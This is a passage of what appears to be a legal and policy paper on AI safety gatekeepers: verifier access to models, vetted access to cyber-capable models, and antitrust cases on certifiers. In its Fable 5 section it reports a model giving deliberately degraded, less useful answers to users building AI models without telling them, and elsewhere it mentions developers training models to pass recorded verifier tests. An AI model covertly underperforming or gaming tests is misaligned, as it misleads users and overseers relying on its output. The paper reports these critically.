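Langenbucher's remedies for unreliable AI certifiers, described earlier, are accreditation, independence rules and disclosure of testing methods. The FRONTIER Act partly provides each. Its licence is a demanding form of accreditation, and its independence rules await regulations. Each report must describe the verifier's methods, but the developer can redact the public copy to protect trade secrets or cybersecurity. Only certain officials can ask the under secretary to review a redaction, so a researcher who suspects that a test was useless would have to persuade one of them to ask.

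The bill departs from Langenbucher's reasoning on liability, which opposes strict liability but does not justify protecting careless certifiers. Congress could make verifiers liable for negligence up to a fixed sum, which would let small firms buy insurance and still give every verifier a financial reason to check carefully. But even with a modest cap, liability might deter some firms from taking the riskiest clients, which is harder to accept while there are so few verifiers.

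All three remedies mainly address leniency. Disclosure would also help a developer that received an unfair report, since it could show that the verifier used a harsher test on that developer's model than on a rival's. It would not help a developer that no verifier will accept as a client. Helping that developer requires an access duty, and competition law has sometimes imposed related duties on bodies that certify products.

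### Evaluators' access to models

Developers' control over who may examine their models can also make evaluators lenient. An evaluator that publishes an embarrassing result may get less time with the next model, or none, so it has a reason to be tactful even if the developer doesn't pay it.

The U.S. House of Representatives' text would require a very large developer to give verifiers timely access to unredacted records, staff, systems and anything else reasonably necessary for the assessment. Refusal would carry a penalty of up to $1 million a day. This provision does not mention model weights, but a verifier could argue that it needs them, for instance to test whether fine-tuning removes a model's safeguards. If the developer restricts access in any material way, the verifier would have to describe the restriction in its report.

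A company still applying for a licence gets no such right. It must convince the under secretary that its benchmarks and methods are adequate, perhaps without having tried them with internal access to a frontier model. Evaluators that developers already favour would find this much easier, so developers could influence which firms become verifiers. Rating agencies faced a similar obstacle because they needed users before they could get official recognition. A public testing facility where applicants could practise on an older model would help.

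Developers also have good reasons to limit access. Anyone who steals a model's weights can run the model without the developer's safeguards, and the developer cannot get the weights back. The bill classes unauthorised access to weights as a critical safety incident. Each verifier's staff and subcontractors are more people a thief could bribe or hack. A verifier with several clients also holds the secrets of competing developers.

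The bill treats these risks inconsistently. For the yearly audit, a developer may forbid note-taking and require auditors to work on its premises, for reasons that include cybersecurity, national security and public safety. Restrictions on verifiers, however, must be "narrowly tailored" to protect trade secrets and confidential business information. The difference may not matter much for the theft of weights, which are presumably trade secrets. It could matter for a list of ways to make a model help with a weapon, which is dangerous even if it has no commercial value.

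Under the AI Act, a notified body starts with documents and data, and can ask for access to the trained model, including its parameters, only after other reasonable means have proved insufficient. This keeps the parameters away from assessors who do not need them. It suits systems whose documents describe their behaviour well, but a frontier model's documents often do not.

Verifiers could also run their tests on the developer's own computers, which would let them fine-tune the weights without taking a copy away. The developer could then record the tests and train its next model to pass them, unless the verifier kept some of its questions hidden. Rotating verifiers every few years would limit both the developer's familiarity with each verifier's tests and the verifier's dependence on one client. But with each rotation, another team would learn how the developer protects its weights.

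## AI developers that restrict their own models on safety grounds

A developer also decides who may use its models. Since early 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI have each limited their strongest hacking tools to users they have vetted. They have serious safety reasons for this, but both also sell security products, so an applicant may be asking a competitor for permission.

### From fifty partners to open applications

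Anthropic initially chose which organisations could use Claude Mythos Preview. In April 2026, it launched Project Glasswing, which gave the model to organisations that maintain critical software so they could fix flaws before attackers had a comparable model. The eleven outside launch partners included Apple, Google and JPMorganChase, and more than 40 other organisations got access. In June, Anthropic added about 150 more, from over 15 countries, for a total of about 200. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) estimates that a major attack on most of these partners could affect more than 100 million people. The first partners had already found over 10,000 serious flaws. Mythos had no formal application programme at this stage, and Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* reports that organisations had spent two months lobbying for access.

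A week later Anthropic launched Fable 5 for the public and Mythos 5 for its vetted partners. Both use the same underlying model, but Anthropic passes Fable 5 users' requests about hacking to a weaker model. After the June export controls, access to Mythos 5 returned first for American organisations. Its successor, Mythos 5.1, was open only to some vetted US organisations until October, according to a summary on a Korean developers' forum, *Anthropic, Cyber Verification Program 3단계 개편* (2026). On 6 October Anthropic merged Glasswing with its Cyber Verification Program and invited security teams to apply.

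OpenAI's Trusted Access for Cyber programme began in February 2026 with automated identity checks for individuals and a limited group of partners. In April OpenAI said it would expand the programme to thousands of individuals and hundreds of teams (Help Net Security, *OpenAI expands its cyber defense program with GPT-5.4-Cyber for vetted researchers*). The programme now governs access to Daybreak, a service with two levels. Daybreak Blue offers general-purpose models with fewer safeguards, and Daybreak Red offers models that OpenAI has trained specially for security work. The newest of these, GPT-6 Cyber, went to a small group of Red customers in November, and the rest were due to receive it within weeks.

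Neither company seems to have published a total since then. Anthropic expects "hundreds of thousands" of organisations, researchers and software maintainers will need such tools, so its June list covered at most about one in a thousand of them.

### What an applicant must show

Under the rules in Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program*, applicants choose one of three tiers.

| Tier | Who can apply | Typical work | Users allowed | Target wait |
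|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defense | Organisations and individuals | Analysing malware, responding to break-ins | No default limit | Two days |
| Red Team | Organisations | Simulated attacks with the owner's permission | 75 | Two weeks, currently longer |
| Specialized | Organisations | Attack tests on power grids or flight systems | 25 | None |

Every applicant must prove their identity, describe their work and secure their accounts. For the Red Team tier, a testing firm also needs outside proof of competence, such as an accreditation or recent public credit for finding a flaw. A small firm with neither can instead show that it has been in business for a year, employs two certified testers and has recently done such work. A new firm may therefore have to wait, although public credit for one good discovery would be enough to qualify. Anthropic reviews applications for the top tier together with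 the US government.

A rejected applicant can keep using Anthropic's public models and reapply after seven days. But in their published terms, neither company promises to explain a refusal or offers an appeal, so an applicant that isn't told why it was rejected has to guess what to change.

Even approved users have little security. Anthropic may withdraw access "in our sole discretion" if it sees activity that violates its policies. OpenAI's contract gives it a broader right to suspend a customer, without a refund, whenever it considers this necessary to protect its services "or its business", which could cover reasons unrelated to safety. According to OpenAI's *Trusted Access for Cyber*, approval also depends partly on the applicant's ability to strengthen "the broader cybersecurity ecosystem", which a well-known firm will find easier to show than a good but obscure one.

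### A supplier that also competes

Gartner, a research firm, expects worldwide spending on AI cybersecurity to reach $51.3 billion in 2026, nearly double the 2025 figure. OpenAI sees this market as an important way to increase sales to businesses, according to *OpenAI debuts new cybersecurity-focused AI model amid growing alarm* (Shao, 2026). Google also competes in this market and now gives vetted defenders a frontier model without its cyber safeguards.

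In August, Anthropic made Mythos 5 available in Claude Security, its product that scans code for flaws and suggests fixes. Its partners' security tools would get the model "soon", according to Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders*. Perhaps Anthropic wanted to try the arrangement first on a product it controlled. Still, if a rival gets the same model a month later, some customers may already have signed with Anthropic.

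A vendor must now get separate approval for each product it wants to build Mythos into, and has to tell Anthropic what the product does and who uses it. Anthropic doesn't yet accept applications for products that let customers prompt the model. These conditions make sense for safety, since a badly designed product could give anyone access to the model. But Anthropic also learns from the applications what its competitors plan to sell.

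OpenAI at first barred approved users from building its restricted models into products for customers. In August it relaxed this rule for a group of partners. *Putting frontier cyber models in more trusted hands* (OpenAI, 2026) names 16 of them, including IBM, Cisco, CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks. Several sell security products, so OpenAI is evidently not trying to shut out every competitor. It may earn more by supplying them. The firms most at risk are smaller ones that compete with those partners. Even if refusing them access broke competition law, a start-up may go out of business before it can sue.

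Approval also has some value as advertising. The security company ArmorCode publicised its acceptance into Anthropic's programme, according to Lagonsin's *ArmorCode gets verified Claude access for cyber defence* (2026), and so did Cycode, another security vendor. If banks came to prefer suppliers with this approval, Anthropic would in effect be certifying security firms. Its checks mostly assess whether a firm can be trusted with the model, and are weaker evidence of how well the firm protects its clients.

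Developers can also see what their customers do with a model. In late October OpenAI began telling Daybreak Blue members that it would use data from personal accounts "to improve our models", even if they had chosen not to share it. Some members feared they would be training their own competition, according to *OpenAI debuts GPT-6 Cyber, touting better performance* (Johnson, 2026). OpenAI then said that members could still opt out of training and that it would use the data only to prevent abuse. Anthropic's programme also requires most members to let it retain their data. A developer probably can't catch misuse without such records, but its customers have to trust it not to use the records for anything else.

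### How large is the advantage?

OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) reports how often the company's models completed requests for advanced security work, such as combining several flaws into one attack. GPT-5.6-Cyber, which was available only to Red users, completed 95.0% of the requests. The general model, GPT-5.6 Sol, completed 1.5% with its normal safeguards and 2.0% with Blue access.

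This gap mostly reflects refusals, and results on tests of skill were mixed. GPT-5.6-Cyber was better at turning known flaws into working attacks on one benchmark, but Sol did better on a harder one under standard conditions and on a test of finding and reporting flaws. A firm that simulates attacks would therefore gain much from Red access, while one that mainly reviews code might gain very little over Blue.

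Mythos Preview had a clearer lead in skill. The R Street Institute cites a benchmark on which Mythos reproduced 83.1% of known vulnerabilities, against 66.6% for Opus 4.6, a public model that therefore missed about twice as many. R Street also cites tests by Aisle, a security start-up, in which all eight open models detected one of Mythos's best-known discoveries. But Aisle gave them the relevant code, and finding the right place to look in an entire operating system is a large part of the work.

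Nobody seems to have measured whether vetted firms win more contracts, or protect their clients better, than similar firms without access. Simply comparing firms with and without access would be misleading, because many early partners were already large and capable. Comparing firms admitted early with similar firms still waiting for a decision would be fairer.

### Fable 5 and the limits on building rival models

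Fable 5 also launched with two limits on people who might build competing models, and the developer's safety and commercial interests in those limits are hard to separate.

The first limit was on distillation, which means copying a model by training another on its answers. Anthropic said it had found large-scale distillation attempts in authoritarian countries, and warned that the copies might lack safeguards. When its filters detected an attempt, Opus 4.8 answered instead, and Anthropic told the user about the switch.

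The second limit covered work on building frontier models, such as designing the systems that train them. Fable 5 still answered these requests, but Anthropic deliberately made the answers less useful without telling the user. It could do this by changing the user's prompt or adjusting the model, according to the system card (Anthropic's technical report on the model) quoted in Interconnects' *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables*. The system card treats this hidden limit separately from distillation, although the Stimson Center's *We Can't Let the Mythos Moment Consolidate AI Power* (2026) describes it as a limit on distillation.

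Fortune (2026) reported that critics felt a tool should either do what a user asks or tell the user that it won't. A researcher who unknowingly gets bad help may abandon a good idea because the experiment failed, while one who knows about a refusal can complain or use another model. Anthropic estimated that the limit would affect about 0.03% of traffic, but nearly all of that traffic would come from the small group of people who build AI models.

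Anthropic apologised within days and made the limit visible, but kept the restriction. Flagged requests now go to Opus 4.8, and the user sees this each time. Software developers who connect to the model directly get a reason for the refusal. Willison, a programmer who writes about AI, welcomed the change but would have preferred Anthropic to drop this category of refusals.

Both limits have a reasonable safety justification, because a careless company could use Fable 5's help to build something dangerous. They also have an obvious commercial one. As Leicht points out in *Cut Off*, a developer will struggle to recover its research costs if others can copy its model within six months. Anthropic defended the hidden limit by appealing to its terms of service, which forbid customers to use Claude to develop competing models. That rule is a poor test of danger, because it applies equally to careful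 and careless competitors. Anthropic vets people who want fewer restrictions on hacking or biology, but it seems to offer nothing similar to people who build models. If safety were the only concern, a competitor with good precautions would probably have some way to qualify for fewer restrictions.

### Head starts and people left out

The R Street Institute objects to developers choosing which defenders get the best tools. It argues that if a bank and an attacker have the same model, the bank has the advantage because it can scan its own source code and fix what it finds, and that making the bank wait for approval only helps attackers who are using other tools. This is persuasive for a bank with private code and a good technical team, but less so for open-source software, whose code the attacker can also read, or for a hospital that needs months to replace old equipment. Anthropic says checking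 and fixing flaws now takes longer than finding them, which is a good reason to give defenders a head start.

Misuse is also hard to reverse. A developer can close an attacker's account, but it can't retrieve stolen medical records or delete attack code that others have copied. Refusing an honest applicant also does damage, but the developer can correct that mistake later.

The Stimson Center accepts that temporary restriction may have been right for Mythos, the first model of its kind. It worries that restricting access will concentrate power in a few companies and agencies while drawing money and attention away from repairing vulnerable systems. It also cites an estimate that open models are only six to nine months behind the best closed ones. Anthropic itself predicted in June that many other companies would have comparable models within six to twelve months. A few months can be valuable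 if defenders use them well, but they can't justify excluding someone from the same model for years. The delay also recurs with each new model, so a security firm that always gets access six months late will have good tools, but never the ones its best-connected competitors are using.

Leicht fears that whole countries could end up in this position. Serving one more user takes scarce computing power, unlike selling one more copy of ordinary software, so developers have less reason to seek foreign customers. The US government may also withhold access as leverage in trade or other disputes. Leicht suggests that allied countries offer American companies cheap energy for data centres in return for guaranteed access. This could work for a country with energy to spare, though a company's guarantee is worth less if Washington can order the company to break it.

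Vetting also costs money, though this excuses delay better than refusal. If 200,000 organisations applied and each review took two hours, the work would keep about 200 people busy for a year. A fee could cover this, but it would burden small applicants most. OpenAI's *Daybreak for Frontline Defenders* commits $1 billion to subsidised access, training and support for essential services, and Anthropic has started a $35 million fund for open-source security. Both programmes may do a lot of good, but the developers still choose the recipients.

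### Keeping the strongest models inside the company

A developer could also refuse to let any outsider use its best model. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) draws on interviews with more than two dozen people familiar with internal debates at the two companies. They said that many employees no longer believe the strongest models can be released safely, and that staff are debating whether to keep future ones for internal use or stop training them. One suggestion is to sell outsiders narrower products for science, mathematics or business instead of general access.

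Under the current programmes, a rejected firm can apply again or try another developer. If the leading developers all kept their best models to themselves, the firm would have no access to any of them. Each developer could use its model to design drugs or find software flaws, then sell the results in competition with its own customers. Something like this may already be happening in mathematics, where unreleased models have produced major proofs. Johnson reports that some mathematicians have questioned whether OpenAI used the work they had done with its models to help solve the same problems.

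The safety argument also differs from the one for Mythos. Vetting can keep a model away from criminals, but it doesn't help much if the model itself is hard to control, because an honest hospital could lose control of it, and so could the developer. An Anthropic spokesperson told Mills that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe" and that the company may slow down or hold back even at a cost to itself. OpenAI said that new safety requirements could delay its releases. Unreleased models have already caused serious incidents, including a break-in at Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models.

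A developer that thinks a model is too dangerous for any customer should also restrict its own staff's use. If it used the model freely to make products, its safety reason for refusing everyone else would be much harder to believe. Outsiders might not be able to tell whether it was restricting its staff, because the model would have no customers to notice when something went wrong. They would depend on independent evaluators, whom the developer could usually keep out.

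## Competition law on bodies that certify products or write standards

A company that thinks a safety gatekeeper has shut it out unfairly can sometimes sue under competition law. In the United States the main statute is the Sherman Act of 1890, whose first section bans agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. That section can apply to certifiers and standards bodies because competitors often run them, so a refusal may amount to an agreement among the applicant's rivals. A certifier that decides alone falls under the Act's monopoly rules instead.

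### Gas burners, boiler parts and plastic pipe

Radiant Burners made a ceramic gas burner for heating houses. It twice asked the American Gas Association for the seal that the association put on burners that passed its tests, and never got it. The association's members included gas utilities and rival burner makers. Radiant alleged that the tests had no objective standards, that its rivals influenced them, and that the utilities refused to supply gas to burners without the seal, which would leave those burners with few buyers.

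The lower courts dismissed the complaint because Radiant had not alleged any harm to the wider public, such as a drop in overall sales of burners. The U.S. Supreme Court revived it in *Radiant Burners, Inc. v. Peoples Gas Light & Coke Co.* (1961). It held that a conspiracy to withhold gas would be illegal without proof of such harm, even if the victim was too small to matter to the economy. The Court did not decide whether Radiant's allegations were true or whether its burner was safe, and it did not hold that refusing a seal is illegal in itself. The seal was a chokepoint because the utilities would not supply gas for burners without it.

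The next case, *American Society of Mechanical Engineers, Inc. v. Hydrolevel Corp.* (1982), concerned a boiler safety code published by the society, a nonprofit known as ASME. The code, which 46 states had adopted, required a device that cuts off a boiler's fuel before the water gets too low. McDonnell & Miller had dominated the market for these devices for decades. In 1971, Hydrolevel won an important customer from McDonnell & Miller with a version that included a time delay.

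A McDonnell & Miller vice president was also vice chairman of the ASME subcommittee that interpreted this part of the code. He and the subcommittee's chairman drafted a letter asking ASME whether a device with a time delay met the code, and they worded it to get a negative answer. ASME's staff passed the letter to the chairman, who wrote the reply. The reply went out on ASME stationery and in effect declared Hydrolevel's product unsafe. Its reasoning was poor, because a device with a time delay could still cut the fuel in time if it was placed high enough in the boiler. But McDonnell & Miller told its sales staff to say that Hydrolevel's product failed the code.

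Hydrolevel complained and got a partial correction, but customers stayed wary, and the company eventually sold its assets for salvage value. ASME investigated and cleared everyone without discovering that the vice president had helped write the question. His role came out only when he testified before a Senate subcommittee, four years after the letter.

The Supreme Court held ASME liable even though the society had gained nothing from the scheme. The letter did harm because people trusted ASME's name, and only ASME could supervise everyone who used it. Justice Powell, writing for three dissenters, objected that a nonprofit faced crippling damages over one fraudulent answer, when it received 20,000 to 30,000 inquiries about the code each year. Courts triple the damages in antitrust cases, and the case settled for $4.75 million. Powell's worry is reasonable, but ASME could have required a second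 engineer to check each reply before its secretary signed it.

Congress partly met this objection in 2004. A standards body that notifies the government of its work can now owe only actual damages, provided its procedures are open and balanced and include appeals. Companies that take part in the work can still owe triple damages. An AI verifier that writes its own tests in private would probably not qualify for the lower amount.

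Safety fears were more genuine in *Allied Tube & Conduit Corp. v. Indian Head, Inc.* (1988). Indian Head made plastic conduit, a tubing for electrical wires, and wanted the National Fire Protection Association to add it to the country's most influential electrical code. An expert panel had approved the proposal, which then needed a simple majority at the association's 1980 annual meeting. Steel conduit makers and their allies recruited 230 people to join the association and vote against it. The steel group spent over $100,000 on fees and expenses, and its group leaders used walkie-talkies to tell the recruits when to vote. The proposal lost by 394 votes to 390. Without the recruits, it would have passed by about 390 to 164.

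The fear that plastic conduit would give off toxic fumes in a high-rise fire had some scientific basis. The jury found that Allied, the largest steel conduit maker, partly believed plastic was unsafe and had broken none of the association's rules. It still found Allied liable for subverting the process and awarded damages of $3.8 million before tripling. Allied could have sent an engineer to argue about the fumes, but none of its recruits spoke at the meeting. The association later approved plastic conduit for low buildings in its 1984 code and for all buildings in 1987.

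### Is there a right to a hearing?

Harold Silver ran two securities firms in Dallas that depended on direct telephone wires to members of the New York Stock Exchange. In February 1959 the exchange ordered its members to disconnect the wires. It gave Silver no warning and repeatedly refused to tell him why. One of his firms soon stopped operating.

In *Silver v. New York Stock Exchange* (1963), the U.S. Supreme Court held that the exchange's decision to cut someone off from its members would ordinarily be an illegal boycott. The exchange argued that a 1934 statute required it to police its members' dealings. The Court said the statute could excuse only those restraints needed to make it work, and protecting investors did not require the exchange to cut someone off without explanation. The Securities and Exchange Commission had no power to review such decisions, so an antitrust suit was the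 main check on them.

A verifier licensed under a federal statute could be in the same position as the exchange. If Congress gave it a safety duty and did not mention antitrust law, a court might excuse the refusals the duty required. But the verifier would find it much harder to defend a refusal it declined to explain.

The U.S. Supreme Court limited this reasoning in *Northwest Wholesale Stationers v. Pacific Stationery* (1985). A buying cooperative of about 100 office supply shops had expelled Pacific without notice, explanation or hearing. The Court held that the lack of a hearing did not determine whether the expulsion was legal, because skipping a hearing could not make a lawful expulsion unlawful and holding one could not excuse an illegal boycott.

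The Court would not presume harm unless the cooperative had market power or sole access to something that shops needed to compete. Without that presumption, judges apply the "rule of reason", under which the claimant must show that the conduct harms competition and the court weighs that harm against any benefits. Pacific could still buy from the cooperative, but without the rebates, which had come to about $10,000 in its last year as a member.

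American antitrust law gives a rejected developer no general right to a hearing. The lack of a hearing may help show that the stated safety reason was a pretext, but the developer must still prove the rest of its case.

### Why most certifiers still win

Plaintiffs usually struggle under the rule of reason. In *Consolidated Metal Products v. American Petroleum Institute* (1988), a manufacturer could not get the institute to certify its new kind of sucker rod when it wanted. Sucker rods connect an oil well's surface machinery to its underground pump. A federal appeals court ruled against the manufacturer, holding that a trade association does not break the law merely by failing to approve a product if it does not force anyone to follow its opinion. Oil companies remained free to buy uncertified rods.

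Other claims fail because the plaintiff must show harm to competition. Suppose ten developers sell similar medical models and a certifier wrongly fails one of them. That developer may go bankrupt, but antitrust law may offer it no remedy, because hospitals still have nine suppliers and may pay no more than before.

Judges also have good reason to defer to honest safety decisions. In *Hydrolevel* the Supreme Court pointed out that nobody was challenging a good-faith reading of the code that had reasonable support in health or safety. A certifier that expected a lawsuit after every failed test would be tempted to pass doubtful products, and the people those products injured would rarely have an antitrust claim. But this deference also protects a sincere certifier that is far too cautious, because Hydrolevel and Indian Head won by showing how their competitors had interfered.

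Fear of antitrust law may discourage useful work on safety. In *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*, Felstead (2025) wants leading developers to test one another's models, share incident reports and agree on standards, but worries that they will hold back even where the law allows them to cooperate. Anthropic asked regulators in 2024 to say what was permitted. The older cases offer some guidance. Developers that run joint tests and publish the results are doing roughly what the petroleum institute did. If they also agreed with cloud companies to deny computing power to anyone who failed, they would be much closer to the gas utilities in *Radiant Burners*. An agreement to pause development when a model crosses a danger threshold, which Felstead also discusses, carries more legal risk because competitors would be agreeing to restrict their own output, which antitrust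 law usually treats harshly.

### Lobbying and state regulators

Under the *Noerr* doctrine, named after a 1961 case, the Sherman Act does not punish companies for asking the government to restrict their competitors. A publicity campaign for a new law keeps this immunity even if it is deceptive, so a large developer could campaign for a certificate that only it could get. The doctrine also generally protects communications like Amazon's report to officials about Anthropic's models, which preceded the June export controls. A company has less protection if it deceives an agency or court that is deciding a particular case.

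Allied claimed this immunity too. Many state and local governments adopted the electrical code with little or no change, so Allied argued that influencing the association was a way of lobbying them. The Supreme Court rejected the argument because no government had given the association official authority and some of the people voting had a financial interest in the result. But the jury awarded damages only for the business that Indian Head lost through the code's own influence on the market, not for harm caused by governments writing the code into law. If a legislature adopted a biased AI standard, a developer might likewise recover only the losses that the standard caused apart from the legislation.

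A second immunity lets states restrict competition when they act as sovereigns. *North Carolina State Board of Dental Examiners v. Federal Trade Commission* (2015) concerned a state agency run mostly by practising dentists. Dentists were earning substantial fees from whitening teeth when other businesses began to do it for less. The dentists complained to the board, mostly about the low prices, and a board official said the board was "going forth to do battle". From 2006 the board sent at least 47 letters ordering people to stop, and many warned that practising dentistry without a licence was a crime. State law did not say that whitening teeth was dentistry. The other businesses stopped offering the service, which the Federal Trade Commission later found a wealth of evidence to suggest was safe.

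The board claimed immunity as a state agency. The Supreme Court held that when people active in a market control the agency that regulates it, the agency is immune only if the state actively supervises it. The supervisor must review the substance of a decision, have the power to veto or change it, and not take part in the market. Having the power to review is not enough if nobody uses it. An independent North Carolina commission reviewed the board's formal rules, but the board sent letters instead of making a rule.

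Being on Connecticut's list of approved verifiers would therefore not by itself give a verifier immunity. The verifier would need a clear state policy of limiting competition and an official who actually reviewed its decisions. Federal agencies don't need immunity, because the Sherman Act does not apply to the federal government. A developer that suspects the White House of delaying its model to help a rival must rely on administrative and constitutional law.

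### The European rule for a gatekeeper that competes

EU competition law bans restrictive agreements and abuse of a dominant position. European judges have been more willing than American ones to condemn a gatekeeper for having inadequate rules. An early example is the 1997 judgment on FNK, a Dutch trade association of crane-hire firms, and SCK, which certified such firms. Certified firms could hire extra cranes only from each other, which shut uncertified firms out of part of the market. The European Commission objected that SCK's scheme was not open enough and did not accept equivalent guarantees from other systems, and the court upheld its finding of an infringement.

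The *Fra.bo* judgment of 2012 applied the EU's rules on free movement of goods. Fra.bo, an Italian company, made copper fittings for water pipes and had a certificate from DVGW, a private German body. DVGW then introduced a test that exposed the fitting's rubber seal to hot water for 3,000 hours, and cancelled the certificate when Fra.bo did not submit a passing result. DVGW had also rejected an earlier report from an Italian laboratory because it had not itself accredited the laboratory. German law presumed that fittings with DVGW's certificate were compliant, and fittings without one were very hard to sell in practice. The EU's Court of Justice held that a private certifier in this position must follow the free movement rules, much as a public authority must. The court did not decide whether the 3,000-hour test was justified.

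Unlike DVGW, which did not sell fittings, some gatekeepers compete with the people they assess. In Greece, anyone who wanted to hold a motorcycle race needed consent from ELPA, a motoring club that organised its own races and sold sponsorship for them. MOTOE, a rival organiser, applied in 2000 and never got permission. The Court of Justice ruled in 2008 that Greece could not give ELPA this power without restrictions, obligations and review. MOTOE did not have to prove that ELPA had acted selfishly, because the power gave ELPA an obvious advantage over its competitors.

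Two judgments of December 2023 developed this into a more detailed rule. The International Skating Union organised competitions, authorised those run by others, and could ban skaters for life if they took part in an unauthorised event. FIFA and UEFA, football's governing bodies, had similar control over new competitions such as the proposed European Super League. The Court accepted that sports bodies may require prior approval. But it held that having this power breaks competition law unless substantive criteria and detailed procedures make its use transparent, objective, non-discriminatory and proportionate. It did not decide that FIFA and UEFA had to approve the Super League.

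Each condition follows from the gatekeeper's conflict of interest. In the earlier invented example, a gatekeeper gave up a $2 million fee by refusing a rival and kept $2.7 million of its own sales. If a gatekeeper can choose its reasons after refusing, nobody can tell whether it refused for safety or for money, so it must state its criteria clearly in advance. The criteria must be objective so that the result depends on evidence about the product. To avoid discriminating, the gatekeeper must put its own product through the same test, with the same wait. It could still choose a test that its own product passes and most rivals fail, so the test must also be no stricter than safety requires.

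These conditions have little effect unless someone independent can check whether they are met. Skaters could challenge the union's decisions only before a sports arbitration court in Switzerland, outside the EU's judicial system. The Court of Justice agreed with the Commission that this arrangement reinforced the infringement, because it made EU competition law harder to enforce.

Under *Northwest*, an American court will not find a refusal unlawful merely because the procedure was bad. A European court may find the power to refuse unlawful if nothing restrains it, even without proof of a bad refusal. The European approach suits AI developers better because a rejected developer can read published criteria but rarely sees a certifier's private discussions. But its strictest form applies only to powerful gatekeepers that also have a business to protect.

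### Who may read the standard?

Published criteria don't help a small company much if it must buy them. Standards bodies often charge for their documents, and one product may have to meet dozens of standards. The European Commission asks private bodies to write harmonised standards, and a manufacturer that follows them gets a legal presumption that its product complies with EU law. Two nonprofits, Public.Resource.Org and Right to Know, asked the Commission for free access to four of these standards, three on toy safety and one on testing coated products for the release of nickel. The Commission refused, to protect the standards bodies' commercial interests.

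In March 2024 the Court of Justice annulled the refusal. It held that harmonised standards are part of EU law, and that people's interest in knowing the law overrode the reasons for secrecy. The Court decided the case under the EU's rules on public access to documents, so it did not have to rule on whether standards can be copyrighted. In a related American case, a federal appeals court held in 2023 that Public.Resource.Org could post standards online, free and without profit, once governments had incorporated them into law.

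The European judgment should also apply to harmonised standards under the AI Act. It does not cover a private verifier's own methods, because no legislator has made them part of the law. A harmonised standard need not contain the exact questions in a test, so free access to the standard need not reveal them.

### An invented verifier with ties to a large developer

Suppose an American verifier gets 40% of its revenue from one large developer, whose engineers hold three of the seven seats on the committee that writes its tests. Regulations under the FRONTIER Act might forbid this, but assume no such rule applies yet. The committee adds a requirement that developers be able to switch off every copy of their models within an hour. The large developer passes easily because it runs its model on its own servers, but a smaller developer fails because its models run on hospitals' own computers.

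The requirement has a real safety purpose, because a developer may be unable to recall a dangerous model from someone else's computer. If the committee discussed the requirement openly and the verifier merely publishes the result, the small developer will probably lose in an American court, because hospitals can still buy its model, just as oil companies could still buy the uncertified rods.

The small developer's case is much stronger if the large developer's engineers proposed the rule to block it and then wrote the verifier's justification. As in *Hydrolevel*, the verifier could be liable even if it gained nothing, though the small developer would still have to find the emails showing what the engineers did. If the hospitals' insurers had also agreed with the large developer to reject models without the certificate, the small developer could rely on *Radiant Burners*. Insurers that each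 decided this independently would not be part of any agreement. If the verifier had acted independently of the large developer, the small developer would have to rely on the law on single firms with monopoly power.

In the EU, the small developer could first challenge the requirement itself, perhaps by offering hospitals software keys that expire every week, so that a dangerous copy would stop working within seven days. The judgment on Dutch cranes suggests that a certifier should at least consider an equivalent safeguard. A court would then have to decide whether the difference between an hour and a week matters for safety, which depends on what the model can do. For a model that reads X-rays, a week may be acceptable. The verifier's ties to the large developer would strengthen the case, but it is uncertain whether three seats and 40% of revenue are enough for the rule on gatekeepers that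 compete to apply.

A victory might come too late in either place. The Supreme Court decided *Hydrolevel* 11 years after the letter and *Allied Tube* eight years after the vote, while the model in the earlier example had a commercial life of 12 months. A court could grant a preliminary injunction within weeks, but the judge would have to be willing to suspend a safety requirement before hearing all the evidence for it.

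## The essential facilities doctrine applied to a safety gatekeeper

A developer that can't show an agreement among its rivals has to argue that one gatekeeper, acting alone, broke the law. American law usually lets even a monopolist choose its customers. The best-known exception is the essential facilities doctrine, under which a monopolist may have to share an input that rivals need to compete and can't reasonably duplicate. American courts now rarely apply it. European courts have a related rule, which they recently made easier to use against digital platforms.

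### What American courts made companies share

The doctrine began with a dispute over how trains crossed the Mississippi at St. Louis. By the early 1900s, 14 railroads jointly owned both railway bridges, the main ferry company and the terminals on each bank. Another railroad could join only if every owner agreed, and it had no practical way to build its own crossing. In *United States v. Terminal Railroad Association* (1912), the Supreme Court let the group survive if it admitted any railroad on just and reasonable terms and let railroads that did not join use the crossing on nearly the same terms as the owners. Disputes over the terms could go to the trial court.

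The Associated Press, a news agency owned by its member newspapers, let each member obstruct applications from local competitors. If a member objected, the applicant needed a majority vote of the membership and had to pay a tenth of everything its competitors in that city had paid the agency since 1900. In 1945 the Supreme Court upheld an order against these rules. The agency could still choose its members, but it could not consider whether an applicant would compete with an existing one. The order therefore imposed a duty of neutrality without giving any newspaper a right to join.

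Both cases involved groups of competitors, but Otter Tail was a single power company that supplied towns in Minnesota and the Dakotas. When some towns decided to run their own electricity systems, it refused to sell them wholesale power or carry power they had bought elsewhere. The Supreme Court held in 1973 that Otter Tail had to do both. The Court found no engineering obstacle and left future disputes about terms to the federal power regulator.

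A federal appeals court turned these cases into a test in *MCI v. AT&T* (1983), after AT&T refused to connect MCI, a long-distance rival, to its local telephone networks. The plaintiff must prove that a monopolist controls the facility, that a competitor can't practically or reasonably duplicate it, that the monopolist denied the competitor use of it, and that providing access was feasible. The court did not have to order access, because the telephone regulator had already done so. It upheld much of the verdict against AT&T but sent the damages back for a new trial.

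### Trinko

The Supreme Court has never adopted the MCI test. In *Verizon v. Trinko* (2004), it declined to recognise or reject the essential facilities doctrine, but gave lower courts several reasons to be wary of it.

The Telecommunications Act of 1996 required Verizon to share its local telephone network with rivals. A New York law firm that was a customer of one rival sued under antitrust law, complaining that Verizon was filling rivals' orders late or not at all. The Supreme Court rejected the claim. It reasoned that forced sharing gives both a company and its rivals less reason to build valuable facilities. It also said that a court ordering sharing must set the price and other terms, which judges do badly, and that negotiations between competitors may help them collude.

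Existing regulation also counted against the claim. An antitrust suit would add little because regulators could already order Verizon to share its network and had penalised it for failing to do so. The Court said that even if the essential facilities doctrine existed, it would have no role where a regulator could compel access and set its terms.

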